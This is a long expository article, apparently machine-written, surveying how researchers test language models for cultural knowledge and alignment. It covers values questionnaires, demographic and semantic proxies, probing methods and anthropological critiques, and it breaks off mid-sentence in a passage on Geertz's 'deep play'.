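# Culture in large language models: how it is measured, the proxies that stand in for it, and attempts to adapt models

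## What researchers mean by culture when they test language models

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to continue or answer what a person types. Chatbots run on these models and have users in many countries. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to find out whether the models contain knowledge of those users' cultures and whether the answers suit the users. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 300 papers on the subject.

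One test asks a model, in effect, whether people in a named country think it is justifiable to claim government benefits to which they have no right. The question comes from the World Values Survey, a questionnaire on beliefs and priorities that research teams give to samples of people around the world. According to QoG's *Justifiable*, a data page from the University of Gothenburg, respondents hear a list of actions and rate each one on a scale of 1 to 10, from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable".

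To use the item on a model, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, rewrote it, along with 18 other moral questions from the survey, as a sentence with blanks: "People in {country} believe {topic} is {judgment}". They filled in the country and the topic, completed the sentence once with "always justifiable" and once with "never justifiable", and read off how probable the model made each version. The score is the difference between the two log probabilities:

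Δ = log p(sentence with the approving term) − log p(sentence with the condemning term)

They averaged this over five pairs of opposed terms, such as right and wrong or ethical and unethical, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to +1. They could not obtain probabilities from chat models such as GPT-4o, so they asked those models for a number on the same scale. The country's average survey answer, also rescaled, counts as the correct score. A model does well if its scores rise and fall with the survey's.

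That sentence with blanks uses a country to define the group and one topic, benefit fraud, to stand for the rest of the group's life. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) calls such stand-ins proxies for culture. The country is a demographic proxy, used for the group, and benefit fraud is a semantic proxy, used for the subject matter.

Countries differ on this item. King's College London found that 2% of Britons in 2022 chose 8 to 10, the answers it counted as "justifiable". The same share is about 4% in the American data file for 2017, based on the case counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of survey data. It is about 27% in the Philippine file for 2019, which IHSN also lists, with a warning that raw counts are not population estimates. But an average hides differences within a country. The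 Philippine answers spread over the whole scale, with 14% at "never" and 12% at "always". Their mean is about 5.3, but only about a quarter of respondents chose 5 or 6, so a model that reproduced the mean exactly would get the item right while describing the view of a minority.

Researchers also don't have to treat the country as the group. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) predicts one person's answer to the same item from other opinions that person has given. A question about benefits also presupposes a state that pays them, and the answers don't measure how the same people cook, joke or address their elders.

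### Knowledge, alignment, competence and adaptation

A prompt is the text given to a model, and small changes to it can alter the result. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023), the earlier study whose method Mohammadi and colleagues extended, found that older models scored substantially worse when it switched to the "People in..." wording. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with accepted answers, which researchers use to compare models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of examples to change how it responds.

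*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different prompt for the benefits question. The prompt casts the model as a participant in a social value survey and tells it to rate each action from 1 to 10 without commentary, but names no country. The answer therefore shows the model's default position, whereas the sentence about "people in" a country tests what the model can report about others. Papers often fail to distinguish the two.

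Cultural knowledge is what a model can correctly state or infer about a group's practices, norms and references. Cultural alignment is how closely the model's own stated values or judgements match the group's. A model may have one without the other. For example, it might accurately report that most Americans condemn benefit fraud, yet answer 6 when asked for its own rating, where the most common American answer is 1. A program that printed "1" in reply to everything would match that answer but contain no information about Americans.

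Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, found two published definitions of cultural alignment. One treats alignment as the process of tailoring a system to mirror a group's beliefs, values and norms. The other treats it as a property of the finished model and extends it to knowledge, art, law, custom and habit as well as morals, which makes it hard to treat cultural knowledge as a separate concept. Pawar and colleagues prefer a broader term, cultural awareness, and treat alignment as part of it.

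Competence is the most loosely used of the four terms. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) takes it from cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method that estimates a competence score for each person from how closely their answers agree with everyone else's. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) defines it as a set of skills: examining one's own assumptions and social privileges, knowing a group's norms without stereotyping its members, and changing one's practice to suit a client. That definition reads like a standard for nurses or social workers, and it is unclear what social privileges a program could have. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) uses the word for something closer to general ability, and argues that training on many languages does not supply this ability by itself. A competence score in one paper may therefore have no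 equivalent in another.

Cultural adaptation means changing a model's output to suit a group, by prompting the model, fine-tuning it or supplying extra information. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) points out that most of this work comes after the model is complete, on the assumption that developers can add cultural grounding late.

### What counts as culture

Adilazuarda and colleagues list three meanings of culture that researchers tend to use without saying so. Culture can be heritage, such as art, music and food. It can be how people deal with each other, such as how they speak in a meeting or show politeness. Or it can be the whole way of life that sets one group apart from another. A benchmark of national dishes and a benchmark of moral opinions may therefore both have "cultural" in their titles but share no content.

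The broadest meaning of culture is also the most common and the hardest to turn into a test. Pawar and colleagues start from the anthropologist Leslie White, who located culture in people's ideas and beliefs, in their interactions, and in objects such as tools and works of art. On this view, an act has little cultural content on its own. The significance of casting a vote, for example, depends on whether it takes place in a democracy or an autocracy. Anthropologists similarly distinguish recording behaviour from thick description, which records what the behaviour means to the people involved. Group membership is also complex, because a person belongs to a region, a religion, a class and a profession at once, and which of these is most relevant depends on the situation.

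Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) offer a more workable scheme in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). They divide the overlap between language and culture into four parts, and later studies have used the same division.

Linguistic form and style is how people phrase what they say. A Polish speaker can offer help in the imperative, which would sound rude in English, where the polite form is a question. Form also varies within one language. Argentine Spanish differs in grammar from the Spanish of Spain, yet a single "Spanish" model may treat them as the same.

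Common ground is the knowledge that members of a group assume they share. It includes concepts and common sense. For example, the Danish word "kop" covers objects that English divides into cups and mugs, so a translator may have to see the object to choose the English word. People nearly everywhere know that a dropped glass of juice makes a mess, but common sense about how and why people hold a wedding varies between groups.

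Aboutness refers to the topics people care to talk about. Researchers have often used beer reviews to test whether software can recognise a favourable opinion, but these reviews mean little where nobody drinks beer. Image collections can also differ in aboutness, as when one is devoted to pizza and another includes vadas, an Indian food.

Objectives and values are the goals people pursue and the conduct they approve of. Hershcovich and colleagues include researchers' own goals, so a research community that prizes novelty or wants every summary to be short has also made a cultural choice.

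Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that the parts overlap. Beer reviews may be irrelevant to one community, which is a matter of aboutness, and offensive to another whose religion forbids alcohol, which is a matter of values. Formality in Japanese is a matter of style that also reflects social hierarchy. The scheme works best as a checklist of what a test has left out. The benefits question, for instance, touches values and almost nothing else. Hershcovich and colleagues also warn against treating language and culture as interchangeable, since English speakers do not share one outlook and the Nordic countries have a fairly homogeneous culture across several languages.

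### The values questionnaires

Tests of values mostly draw on a handful of older instruments, none of which their makers designed with language models in mind.

The World Values Survey has run in waves since 1981 and has reached more than 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. An eighth wave began in January 2024. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* describes a joint dataset for 2017 to 2022 that combines the World Values Survey with its European sister survey and holds interviews with over 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions. Researchers can download the answers for free, which helps explain why they are a popular reference for judging models' answers.

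The Inglehart–Welzel map condenses the survey into two dimensions and plots each country as a point. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the importance of religion. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how much autonomy individuals have in planning their lives. Scores come from a small number of items. For the traditional–secular axis, IFFS's *Inglehart's values* lists questions on the importance of God, abortion, national pride and respect for authority, plus an index of the qualities, such as obedience or independence, that respondents mention. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the drift of richer and better educated populations towards the upper right of the map as "emancipatory moral progression", so studies that use the map should not treat its axes as neutral.

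Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist, worked from a survey of IBM employees. As the online exhibition on Geert Hofstede recounts, he had some 117,000 questionnaires about pay, bosses and working conditions, and found the clearest patterns when he averaged the answers by country. Secretaries and engineers answered differently, but ranking the countries by their secretaries gave the same order as ranking them by their engineers. He grouped questions whose country averages moved together and called each group a dimension. There are now six, each with a scale of roughly 0 to 100, and Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* explains them along these lines:

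- Power distance: how far the less powerful accept and expect an unequal distribution of power.
- Individualism, as against collectivism: how far people feel independent of larger groups.
- Masculinity, as against femininity: how far a society expects men to be tough and prizes winning.
- Uncertainty avoidance: how much anxiety the unknown provokes, which is not the same as dislike of risk.
- Long-term orientation: whether people prepare for a changing future or take the past as their moral guide.
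- Indulgence, as against restraint: how freely people may follow their impulses and enjoy life.

The labels can mislead. The masculinity dimension, for example, got its name because men consistently scored higher than women, but its questions were about matters such as recognition and pleasant colleagues, not gender roles. Hofstede (2011), in *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, insisted that these dimensions compare societies and that comparing individuals requires different ones. The instruments are also not fully independent, because the researcher Michael Minkov derived the indulgence dimension from World Values Survey data.

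Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, began with the individual. In *Basic Human Values*, he names ten values that he argues people in all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as power and achievement next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, pursuing personal success can get in the way of helping others. He summarises the circle with two broader contrasts, self-enhancement against self-transcendence and openness to change against conservation. Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. In his account, people everywhere hold the same set of values but rank them differently.

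### WEIRD samples

Much of what psychologists know about people comes from studying a narrow group. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich and colleagues called this group WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and objected to drawing conclusions about all humans from such samples. *Accelerating the science and practice of psychology beyond WEIRD biases* cites an early count in which up to 95% of participants in leading American journals came from populations that make up about 12% of humanity. A repeat of the count for 2014 to 2018 found up to 93%. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* adds that many participants are students on introductory psychology courses, who are not typical even of their own countries.

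Language model researchers have borrowed the term "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) to describe training text that comes mostly from such societies, and model answers that resemble the opinions of people there. The term is more useful for warning that a sample is narrow than for naming a culture, since "non-WEIRD" covers most of the people on earth. The West also contains as many different groups as anywhere else, as Adilazuarda and colleagues remark.

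### The harms that researchers fear

Culture matters for some uses of a model but not others. Pawar and colleagues contrast mathematical reasoning, where it makes no difference, with hate speech detection, where what counts as offensive varies with local norms. When culture does matter, one worry is that a system that misses what a user takes for granted may misread the request or reply in a grating tone, and the user may lose trust in it and stop using it. The stakes could be higher in medicine. People express emotion differently in different cultures, and Hershcovich and colleagues fear that software that looks for signs of depression in writing could misdiagnose people whose style it does not recognise.

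Stereotyping is a separate concern, and serving users better does not automatically remove it. A model that has learned something about a country may apply it to everyone from there, despite the differences between them. Tailoring answers could make this worse.

Language models could also reduce cultural variety. Adilazuarda and colleagues note that if models favour the dominant cultures and many people use them to write and learn, the result could be a cycle in which cultures grow more alike. A model could also reduce variety within a country by presenting a disputed question as one on which everybody there agrees. None of these concerns is evidence that users have actually been harmed.

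Hershcovich and colleagues describe a conflict between respecting a group's values and protecting the people whom some of those values hurt, such as women in a society with sexist attitudes. This conflict would remain even if a model fitted a culture perfectly. They offer no formula for resolving it, but they advise working with members of the culture, who are best placed to judge which of its attitudes an outsider's software may properly challenge.

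## The 2024 survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues: demographic and semantic proxies

The terms "demographic proxy" and "semantic proxy" come from a literature review. Several of the reviewers work at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, and MBZUAI's *Culture and bias in LLMs* (2024) recounts how they came to write it. Among other things, they wanted to learn how language model researchers defined culture, and they did not expect to find that no one had defined it.

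Adilazuarda and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers on natural language processing, for the words "culture" and "cultural". They then searched Google Scholar for "culture + LLM" and added papers from other conferences. They left out papers on speech recognition and on systems that combine text with images, and filtered the rest by hand. The first version of the survey, from March 2024, covered 39 papers published between 2020 and 2024. The final version, from November 2024, covers more than 90, and its counts use 90 as the total.

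Adilazuarda and colleagues read each paper to record its definition of culture, its method of questioning models, and the languages and cultures it studied. They found no explicit definitions. At most, a paper described culture as a group's way of life. So they recorded what each paper used in place of a definition and sorted the resulting twelve labels into two groups. In the first version's chart, seven labels describe people (region, language, gender, race, religion, education and ethnicity) and five describe subject matter (names, food and drink, emotions and values, social and political relations, and basic actions and technology). The scheme is therefore based on what researchers had already done, not on a theory of culture.

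The first version also had a third dimension, for how language and culture interact. It included aboutness, common ground, and objectives and values from the scheme of Hershcovich and colleagues, but not linguistic form and style. The final version no longer treats these categories as a type of proxy, which removes some double counting, since a paper on moral opinions could appear under "emotions and values" in one dimension and "objectives and values" in another.

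### Whose culture, and which part of it

Demographic proxies stand in for the group and are not limited to countries. Examples from Adilazuarda and colleagues include ethnicity (Masai culture), religion (Islamic culture), age (Gen Z culture) and region (Indonesian culture), along with class, race, gender and language. Researchers can also combine attributes, as in a study of the Indian middle class.

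Semantic proxies, which stand in for a culture's content, include values, food, kinship terms and etiquette. The survey takes a fuller list of possible subjects from a study of word meanings, which has 21 "semantic domains". Five concern nature and the senses: animals, agriculture and vegetation, the physical world, the body, and sense perception. Another five cover daily life: the house, clothing and grooming, food and drink, basic actions and technology, and the modern world. Kinship, possession, social and political relations, and speech and language concern dealings between people. Two domains concern the mind, one covering cognition and the other emotions and values. The rest are more abstract: motion, time, quantity, spatial relations and function words.

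The list comes from Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, who had a different purpose. They wanted to know whether words that translate each other really mean the same thing, and compared the words for 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages. Their method uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. For the English word "beautiful", it finds the 100 closest English words in the study, translates them into French, and checks whether they are similarly close to "beau". "Colourful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "beautiful", for example, but "multicolore" has a similarity of only 0.22 to "beau". The correlation r between the two sets of similarities measures alignment in one direction. The score for a concept c is the average of both directions:

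a(c) = ½ [r(English → French) + r(French → English)]

Thompson and colleagues used the domains to sort their results. They took them from the chapters of the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, a reference work that arranges vocabulary by topic, so the domains were not chosen for being especially cultural. Adilazuarda and colleagues adopted them for the survey and describe them as areas where culture strongly influences how people use words, but Thompson and colleagues' results differ by domain. Overall, words aligned better between languages whose speakers shared more cultural traits. The link was strongest for food and drink (a correlation of 0.29), followed by time, animals and the body. It was weakest, and not statistically significant, for motion, basic actions, emotion and cognition.

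This raises a doubt about tests of language models, because those tests use emotions and values more than any other domain. Values can still be a reasonable choice, since two peoples may use a word like "duty" in the same contexts and disagree about what duty requires. But the fact that a domain is on the list is not evidence that it is a good place to look for cultural differences.

The demographic proxy specifies whose culture a test is about, and the semantic proxy specifies which part of that culture. A researcher studying Indonesia can ask about food, funerals or pronouns, and a researcher studying food can compare countries, religions or age groups. The final version of the survey therefore treats the two proxies as independent. The first version said they were not, and gave the moral values of a particular country as its example. But that example combines one proxy of each type, which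 independence allows. Independence here means only that researchers can choose the two proxies separately when designing a test. They may still use some combinations more often than others, and a group's religion may still affect its food.

Three datasets from the survey illustrate the classification. CulturalRecipes contains recipes in Mandarin Chinese and English, for testing whether a model can adapt a dish from one cuisine to the other. EtiCor contains etiquette rules for more than 50 countries, taken from the "do's and don'ts" pages of travel websites. COPAL-ID tests common-sense reasoning in Indonesian and concentrates on Jakarta, because its creators found it difficult to define one general culture even within a country.

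| Dataset | Demographic proxy | Semantic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalRecipes | Language: Mandarin Chinese and English | Food and drink |
| EtiCor | Region: countries, in five larger groups | Etiquette |
| COPAL-ID | Region and language: Jakarta, Indonesian | Many domains at once |

CulturalRecipes is easy to assign to a domain, but the other datasets are harder. Etiquette is not one of the 21 domains, and could go under social relations or values. The chart in the survey's first version lists EtiCor under a region but no semantic domain. The text of that version describes COPAL-ID as implicitly covering many domains, while the chart lists it under emotions and values. Any count of papers by domain therefore depends partly on how such datasets are classified.

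Names are harder to classify because the same name can be a demographic or a semantic proxy, depending on how a researcher uses it. Adilazuarda and colleagues add the names of people and places to the semantic proxies, although Thompson's list does not include them. But a personal name often indicates who someone is. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, gives the example of CrowS-Pairs, a test for stereotypes. The English version used "Amy" to stand for women and "Tyrone" for African American men, whereas the French version named the groups directly. "Tyrone" is a demographic proxy in that test, but it would be a semantic proxy in a test of whether a model knows which names are common in the United States.

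### Which proxies researchers chose

Region and language are the most common proxies. Of the 90 papers, 37 use region, 35 use language and 17 use both, but it is unclear whether the 17 are also counted in the 37 and the 35. The number of papers that use region or language is 55 if they are and 89 if they aren't. The survey's first version suggests the lower total. It reported 19, 19 and 13 out of 39 papers, and since these add up to 51, the 13 must have been included in the other two figures. Its chart also lists 13 papers under both headings. If Adilazuarda and colleagues counted the same way in the final version, more than a third of its papers use neither.

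*CultureMINE* (2026), a newer survey of datasets and methods for improving models' cultural abilities, finds an even heavier reliance on the same two attributes. Language is the main proxy in 72.8% of its papers, geography in 22.2%, and other attributes in the remaining 5%. These figures suggest that other attributes remain rare, but they don't establish a trend, because *CultureMINE* covers a different kind of paper and assigns each one a single main proxy. Coverage within each proxy is also uneven. Among papers that use language and compare no more than ten groups, over half include English and about a third include Chinese, while 104 of the 113 languages appear fewer than 20 times.

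Convenience explains much of the preference for language. Every question to a model is in some language, but a user seldom states a religion, a social class or a local way of doing things. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) argues that language becomes the default marker of culture for this reason. A medical question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. They have different clinics and different beliefs about illness, and a model can't tell from the language alone which of them is asking.

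Emotions and values are the most common semantic proxy, used in 25 of the 55 papers that have one. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this a majority, but it is 45%. In the survey's first version, the share was 19 of 32, or 59%. They attribute the popularity of values partly to interest in AI ethics and partly to the supply of ready-made questions, such as those in the World Values Survey and the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test of moral reasoning. They found a few datasets on food, but no studies on quantity, time, kinship, pronouns, spatial relations or the body, among other domains, and none on aboutness. Thompson and colleagues found a comparatively strong link between word meaning and culture for time and the body.

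Hindi has three words for "you": the formal "aap", the ordinary "tum" and the familiar "tu". The right choice depends on the speakers' ages, social power and relationship. In work that the survey describes, researchers found that ChatGPT had learned a much simpler rule. It used "aap" when the English sentence was polite, "tu" when it contained slang, and "tum" otherwise. A user could find this rude or stiff even if the model reported Indian moral opinions perfectly, so a test of values can miss the problem.

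Caste is largely absent from the surveyed papers. Adilazuarda and colleagues explain that researchers choose demographic proxies in line with Western discussions of diversity and inclusion, which focus on race and gender. Even for race and gender, researchers mostly study how models stereotype a group and seldom study the group's own culture.

Monojit Choudhury, who co-wrote the survey, also worked on a study of how models treat caste and race. According to MBZUAI, the researchers had eight models generate conversations about applicants for jobs as software developers, doctors, nurses or teachers. They identified each applicant as Black or white, or as Brahmin or Dalit, and used names typical of each group. They then scored 1,920 conversations for harms that do not involve offensive words. The open-source models produced more harmful conversations about caste, and OpenAI's models did better.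 Five of the eight models also produced more harmful text about older occupations, such as teaching and medicine, which higher castes once reserved for themselves. A test that used only "India" as its demographic proxy would not have distinguished the Brahmin applicants from the Dalit ones.

### How researchers question the models

Adilazuarda and colleagues also classify the ways of probing a model, which means testing it with chosen inputs and comparing its answers. Black-box probing uses only the model's responses. White-box probing examines the model's internal workings, such as attention maps, which record how strongly the model weighs one word when it processes another. Nearly all the studies use black-box methods, and Adilazuarda and colleagues found no white-box study of culture. They consider this a serious gap because they expect white-box methods to be easier to interpret and probably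 more robust.

In discriminative probing, the model chooses from a set of answers. The survey's example, from a study by Yong Cao and colleagues, is another version of the question about government benefits. It asks what people in a named country believe and offers the options "never justifiable", "something in between" and "always justifiable". Researchers can score the choice against survey data automatically. In generative probing, the model writes freely, and a person may have to read the result. SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes covering 178 countries, came from this kind of test. Its makers showed models a few pairs of a nationality and a trait and let them continue the list.

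Discriminative and generative probing can be hard to tell apart. Mohammadi and colleagues used a sentence with blanks and compared the probabilities of fixed endings, so the model neither selected an option nor wrote its own answer. This seems closest to discriminative probing, but the chart in the survey's first version lists CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences, under generative probing.

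Most tests are single-turn, meaning the researcher puts the cultural setting and the question into one prompt. Cao and colleagues introduced multi-turn probing, in which the researcher continues the conversation after the model answers. They asked a model how important interesting work is to an average Chinese person, then challenged its reply. They told the model it was wrong and supplied a correction, mentioned a Chinese friend who held a different view, and insisted on a claim that contradicted the correction. A model that gives a good answer at first but abandons it under this pressure would pass a single-turn test.

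Most researchers introduce the culture by naming a group, but some state only a value. One study gave models the story of Heinz, a man who considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife, along with a moral principle to follow. Models sometimes gave their usual answer even when the principle required a different one. Since the principle was in the prompt, ignorance of it can't explain the failure, which suggests that telling a model what a culture values may not be enough.

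### Six gaps, and a defence of proxies

The final version of the survey lists six gaps in the research:

- **Definitions.** None of the papers acknowledges how hard culture is to define or engages critically with social science on the subject. Adilazuarda and colleagues ask future researchers to state which proxies their datasets represent.
- **Coverage.** Values have received much attention, and most other semantic domains have received none.
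- **Robustness and interpretability.** Results may depend on the form of a prompt, and nobody has used white-box methods to find out why a model answers as it does.
- **Languages.** Most of the datasets are in English, and translation loses whatever has no equivalent in the other language.
- **Situated studies.** Researchers have not examined which proxies matter when people from a particular culture use a particular application.
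- **Other disciplines.** Papers seldom draw on anthropology or on research into how people interact with computers.

The lack of situated studies limits what test scores can show about a model's use in practice. An application may need only a few semantic domains. A recipe assistant, for example, has to know about food but may never get a question about benefit fraud. Developers can also supply missing facts in the prompt or connect the model to a database. A poor score on a cultural benchmark is therefore a reason to examine an application, but not proof that it fails its users. The survey's first version made this point in passing, and the final version gives it its own heading.

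Despite these criticisms, Adilazuarda and colleagues defend proxies. They accept that reducing a culture to a few attributes is sociologically problematic, but consider it useful in practice. Their argument has some force, because even a researcher with an excellent theory of culture would have to choose a subject to ask about and a group to answer. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* similarly calls proxies partly unavoidable and recommends treating them as partial evidence of how people live and communicate. It warns that a benchmark can look cross-cultural while testing only a narrow part of culture, such as answers to a national values questionnaire.

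The defence supports using proxies in general but doesn't justify any particular one. Suppose one team studies Indian culture by asking about India and another by asking questions in Hindi. The scheme labels the first proxy as region and the second as language, but provides no way to decide which is better, or whether either is good enough. Deciding would require evidence about people, such as whether members of the group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders on the subject in question. The survey doesn't collect such evidence or claim to. Its recommendation that authors name their proxies would make weak choices easier to spot, but an author could follow it and still use a poor proxy. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025), a review of 20 benchmarks, credits the taxonomy with exposing the field's reliance on shortcuts.

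*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* also covers less than its title suggests. It reviews how researchers test models but, according to its limitations section, leaves out techniques for modelling culture and reducing bias.

### Two other ways to organise the field

Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen do cover adaptation. They review 127 publications, and start from the definition that their predecessors had found missing. For them, culture consists of the ideas, language and practices that people in a society share, and that arise and change as those people interact. They divide it into three branches with eleven elements:

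| Branch | Elements |
|---|---|
| Ideational | Concepts; knowledge; values; norms and morals; artifacts |
| Linguistic | Dialects; styles, registers and genres |
| Social | Relationships; context; communicative goals; demographics |

Liu and colleagues differ most from the 2024 survey in how they use demographics. In the survey, demographic attributes define the group whose culture a test is about. Liu and colleagues make them one of eleven elements and use them to describe differences between people. A household living on less than $50 a month, for instance, will own different things from one living on $5,000. Using demographics this way makes variation within a country easier to see. Tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so a question about "Chinese" tofu pudding has no single right answer. But the scheme is less convenient for checking whom a test claims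 to represent, which is the first thing to check when a benchmark has a country in its name.

The two surveys also classify some of the same work differently. Adilazuarda and colleagues place FORK, a set of questions about food customs, under food and drink, while Liu and colleagues list it under values, as a test of bias. Both choices are reasonable, since one reflects the topic of the questions and the other the purpose of the test. EtiCor, which had no obvious place among the 21 domains, fits easily under norms and morals. Whether researchers have "mostly studied values" can therefore depend on the classification scheme.

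Liu and colleagues also find that most researchers rely on the boundaries of countries and standard languages, and they consider the social branch neglected. Datasets rarely include, for example, communication between an employee and a manager, or an indirect refusal that avoids an argument. Liu and colleagues describe developing culturally adapted models as an emerging area, with most effort so far going into data and evaluation.

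Pawar and colleagues cover a wider range of work, including studies of images, video and audio. They arrange papers by practical stage, from creating data to making models more culturally aware to testing the result. This arrangement is more useful for building a dataset than a list of semantic domains, because it separates automatic collection, human work and mixtures of the two. It is less useful for identifying what a dataset leaves out.

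Pawar and colleagues' account of awareness adds a step that is missing from a grid of proxies. Before it can apply any cultural knowledge, a model has to recognise the situation it is in and decide whether culture matters there. They observe that most datasets supply the context and so do not test this step. When a prompt begins with "People in Indonesia", the model does not have to work out that the question is cultural or which group it concerns. They also draw on the anthropologist Edward Hall, who distinguished communication that spells things out from communication that relies on what people already share. In Japan, "haragei", literally "belly talk", depends on understandings that nobody puts into words. Such understandings are hard to find in a collection of text.

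Later researchers have not settled on one scheme. *The Culture Funnel*, for example, summarises the division into semantic and demographic proxies but uses a framework from anthropology for its own analysis.

### From a description to a criterion

The 2024 survey uses its two terms to describe what researchers did, but some later papers use them to define culture itself. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) defines culture, for the purposes of language technology, "as an intersection of demographic and semantic proxies". It presents this definition as following the survey, which Choudhury also co-authored.

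Under this definition, Saha and colleagues count Indonesian males, language researchers with a social media presence, and dog lovers from Albuquerque as cultures. Any subset of the proxies can define a culture, and there are more than two million ways to choose one or more of the 21 semantic domains, even before choosing a group. They argue that no collection of test questions could cover so many cultures, so a good score shows only that a model knows the cultures in the test. They conclude that researchers should build and test for "meta-cultural competence", the ability to notice an unfamiliar culture and learn about it quickly.

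The count of cultures reaches the millions partly because of how culture is defined. According to the same paper, a culture arises where groups differ in their way of life and feel a distinction between "us" and "them". Combining a city with an interest doesn't show whether a group, such as dog lovers in Albuquerque, meets that condition. There would still be a case for testing how models handle unfamiliar groups if there were only a few thousand cultures, because existing benchmarks cover far fewer.

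In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) use demographic proxies to decide which texts are cultural. ExCAM is a set of language models they trained to find cultural mistakes in other models' writing. It reads an instruction and a response, lists the errors, and explains each one. A response's score starts at zero and drops by one point for each minor error and five for each major error. Leiter and colleagues built the training and test data from nine existing benchmarks. They treated the verified answers as correct, and made faulty examples by substituting wrong options or having a language model insert mistakes. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and faulty examples, ExCAM judged about 80% correctly, over ten percentage points more than GPT-5.

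To decide what belongs in such a dataset, Leiter and colleagues count a sample as related to culture if it contains at least one explicit or implicit demographic proxy, such as region, name, ethnicity or religion, that connects it to a group of people. They credit this criterion to the 2024 survey. They gave human annotators the same criterion and added that the language of a task does not count by itself. They also used the language model that inserted mistakes to check whether each sample was related to culture, and discarded those that failed.

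This criterion drops the semantic half of the scheme. Taken literally, it includes an arithmetic problem in which Amina buys six apples, because the name "Amina" suggests a group. It excludes advice on how to behave at a funeral that mentions no country, religion or people, even though such advice may be full of one society's assumptions. It also treats names as demographic proxies, although the survey classed them as semantic.

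Leiter and colleagues justify the rule by saying that it accommodates the datasets they had chosen. When the rule is used to collect examples, including too many does little harm. Leaving out relevant ones matters more, because a model's cultural assumptions often show when nobody has mentioned a group. For example, a user might ask for wedding advice and receive a plan for a white dress and a church, though neither the request nor the reply names a cultural group.

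A demographic proxy also affects what counts as a mistake. In one example from Leiter and colleagues, a model has to answer an opinion question as a typical person from Malaysia and replies "Not well at all". ExCAM should report an error, because the most common answer in Malaysia was "Not too well". But many Malaysians may have given the model's answer, and the report would class their opinion as a cultural mistake.

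## Anthropological accounts of culture and what they say about the tests

Anthropologists have argued for more than a century about what culture is. Their accounts raise different objections to tests that give each country one correct answer, and some of these objections are much easier to meet than others.

Franz Boas published *The Mind of Primitive Man* in 1911, when many scholars still ranked peoples from primitive to civilised. He rejected such rankings and argued that scholars should understand each culture on its own terms and through its own history. He also objected to describing a people with a list of traits. A test in his spirit would ask a model to explain a practice as well as name it. It might ask which sweet people eat at a festival and how that sweet became part of it. A program could check the historical facts, but a person would have to judge the explanation. Boas objected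 to ranking peoples, which doesn't rule out ranking models. His objection does apply to any scale on which one end counts as progress, as on the World Values Survey's map.

### Geertz's winks and cockfights

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the term "thick description" famous. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) described culture as "webs of significance" that people spin and live in. He saw the study of culture as a search for meaning, closer to literary criticism than to experimental science.

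He borrowed the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined several boys contracting their right eyelids. One has a twitch, another is winking at a friend, and a third is making fun of the wink. A camera would record the same movement each time, and a thin description includes only that movement. A thick description includes what each boy is doing. Winking and parodying a wink are possible only because the boys share a convention that makes a wink a signal.

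For Geertz, a good account of a culture distinguishes winks from twitches, and real winks from mimicked ones. Researchers could turn this into a test by writing several short stories in which a boy makes the same eyelid movement, then asking a model what he is doing in each. They would know the right answers because they wrote the stories.

Real events are harder to test, because the participants may disagree about what happened. In 1968, an informant told Geertz about an incident in Morocco in 1912. Robbers had killed two people visiting a Jewish trader named Cohen and stolen his goods. Cohen then joined a local sheikh and some armed men in seizing the sheep of the robbers' tribe, and the tribe agreed to give him 500 of them as damages. The French authorities, who had banned the trade pacts his claim rested on, accused him of spying for rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep. A multiple-choice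 question about whether the raid was theft, debt collection or rebellion would have to favour one side's answer. A better test would ask for the Jewish, Berber and French interpretations separately, and a grader could check each against the record.

In *Deep Play*, a reprint of a 1972 essay, Geertz (2005) interprets cockfighting in Bali. He and his wife moved to a village of about 500 people in 1958, and almost everyone ignored them. About ten days later, police raided an illegal cockfight. The couple ran away with everyone else, and the next morning the villagers began to tease and accept them.

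The essay takes its title from Jeremy Bentham, who used "deep play" for gambling with stakes so high that taking part is irrational. Suppose a man has £1,000 and bets £500 on an even chance. If each extra pound is worth slightly less to him than the one before, the bet makes him worse off on average, even though his expected wealth stays the same:
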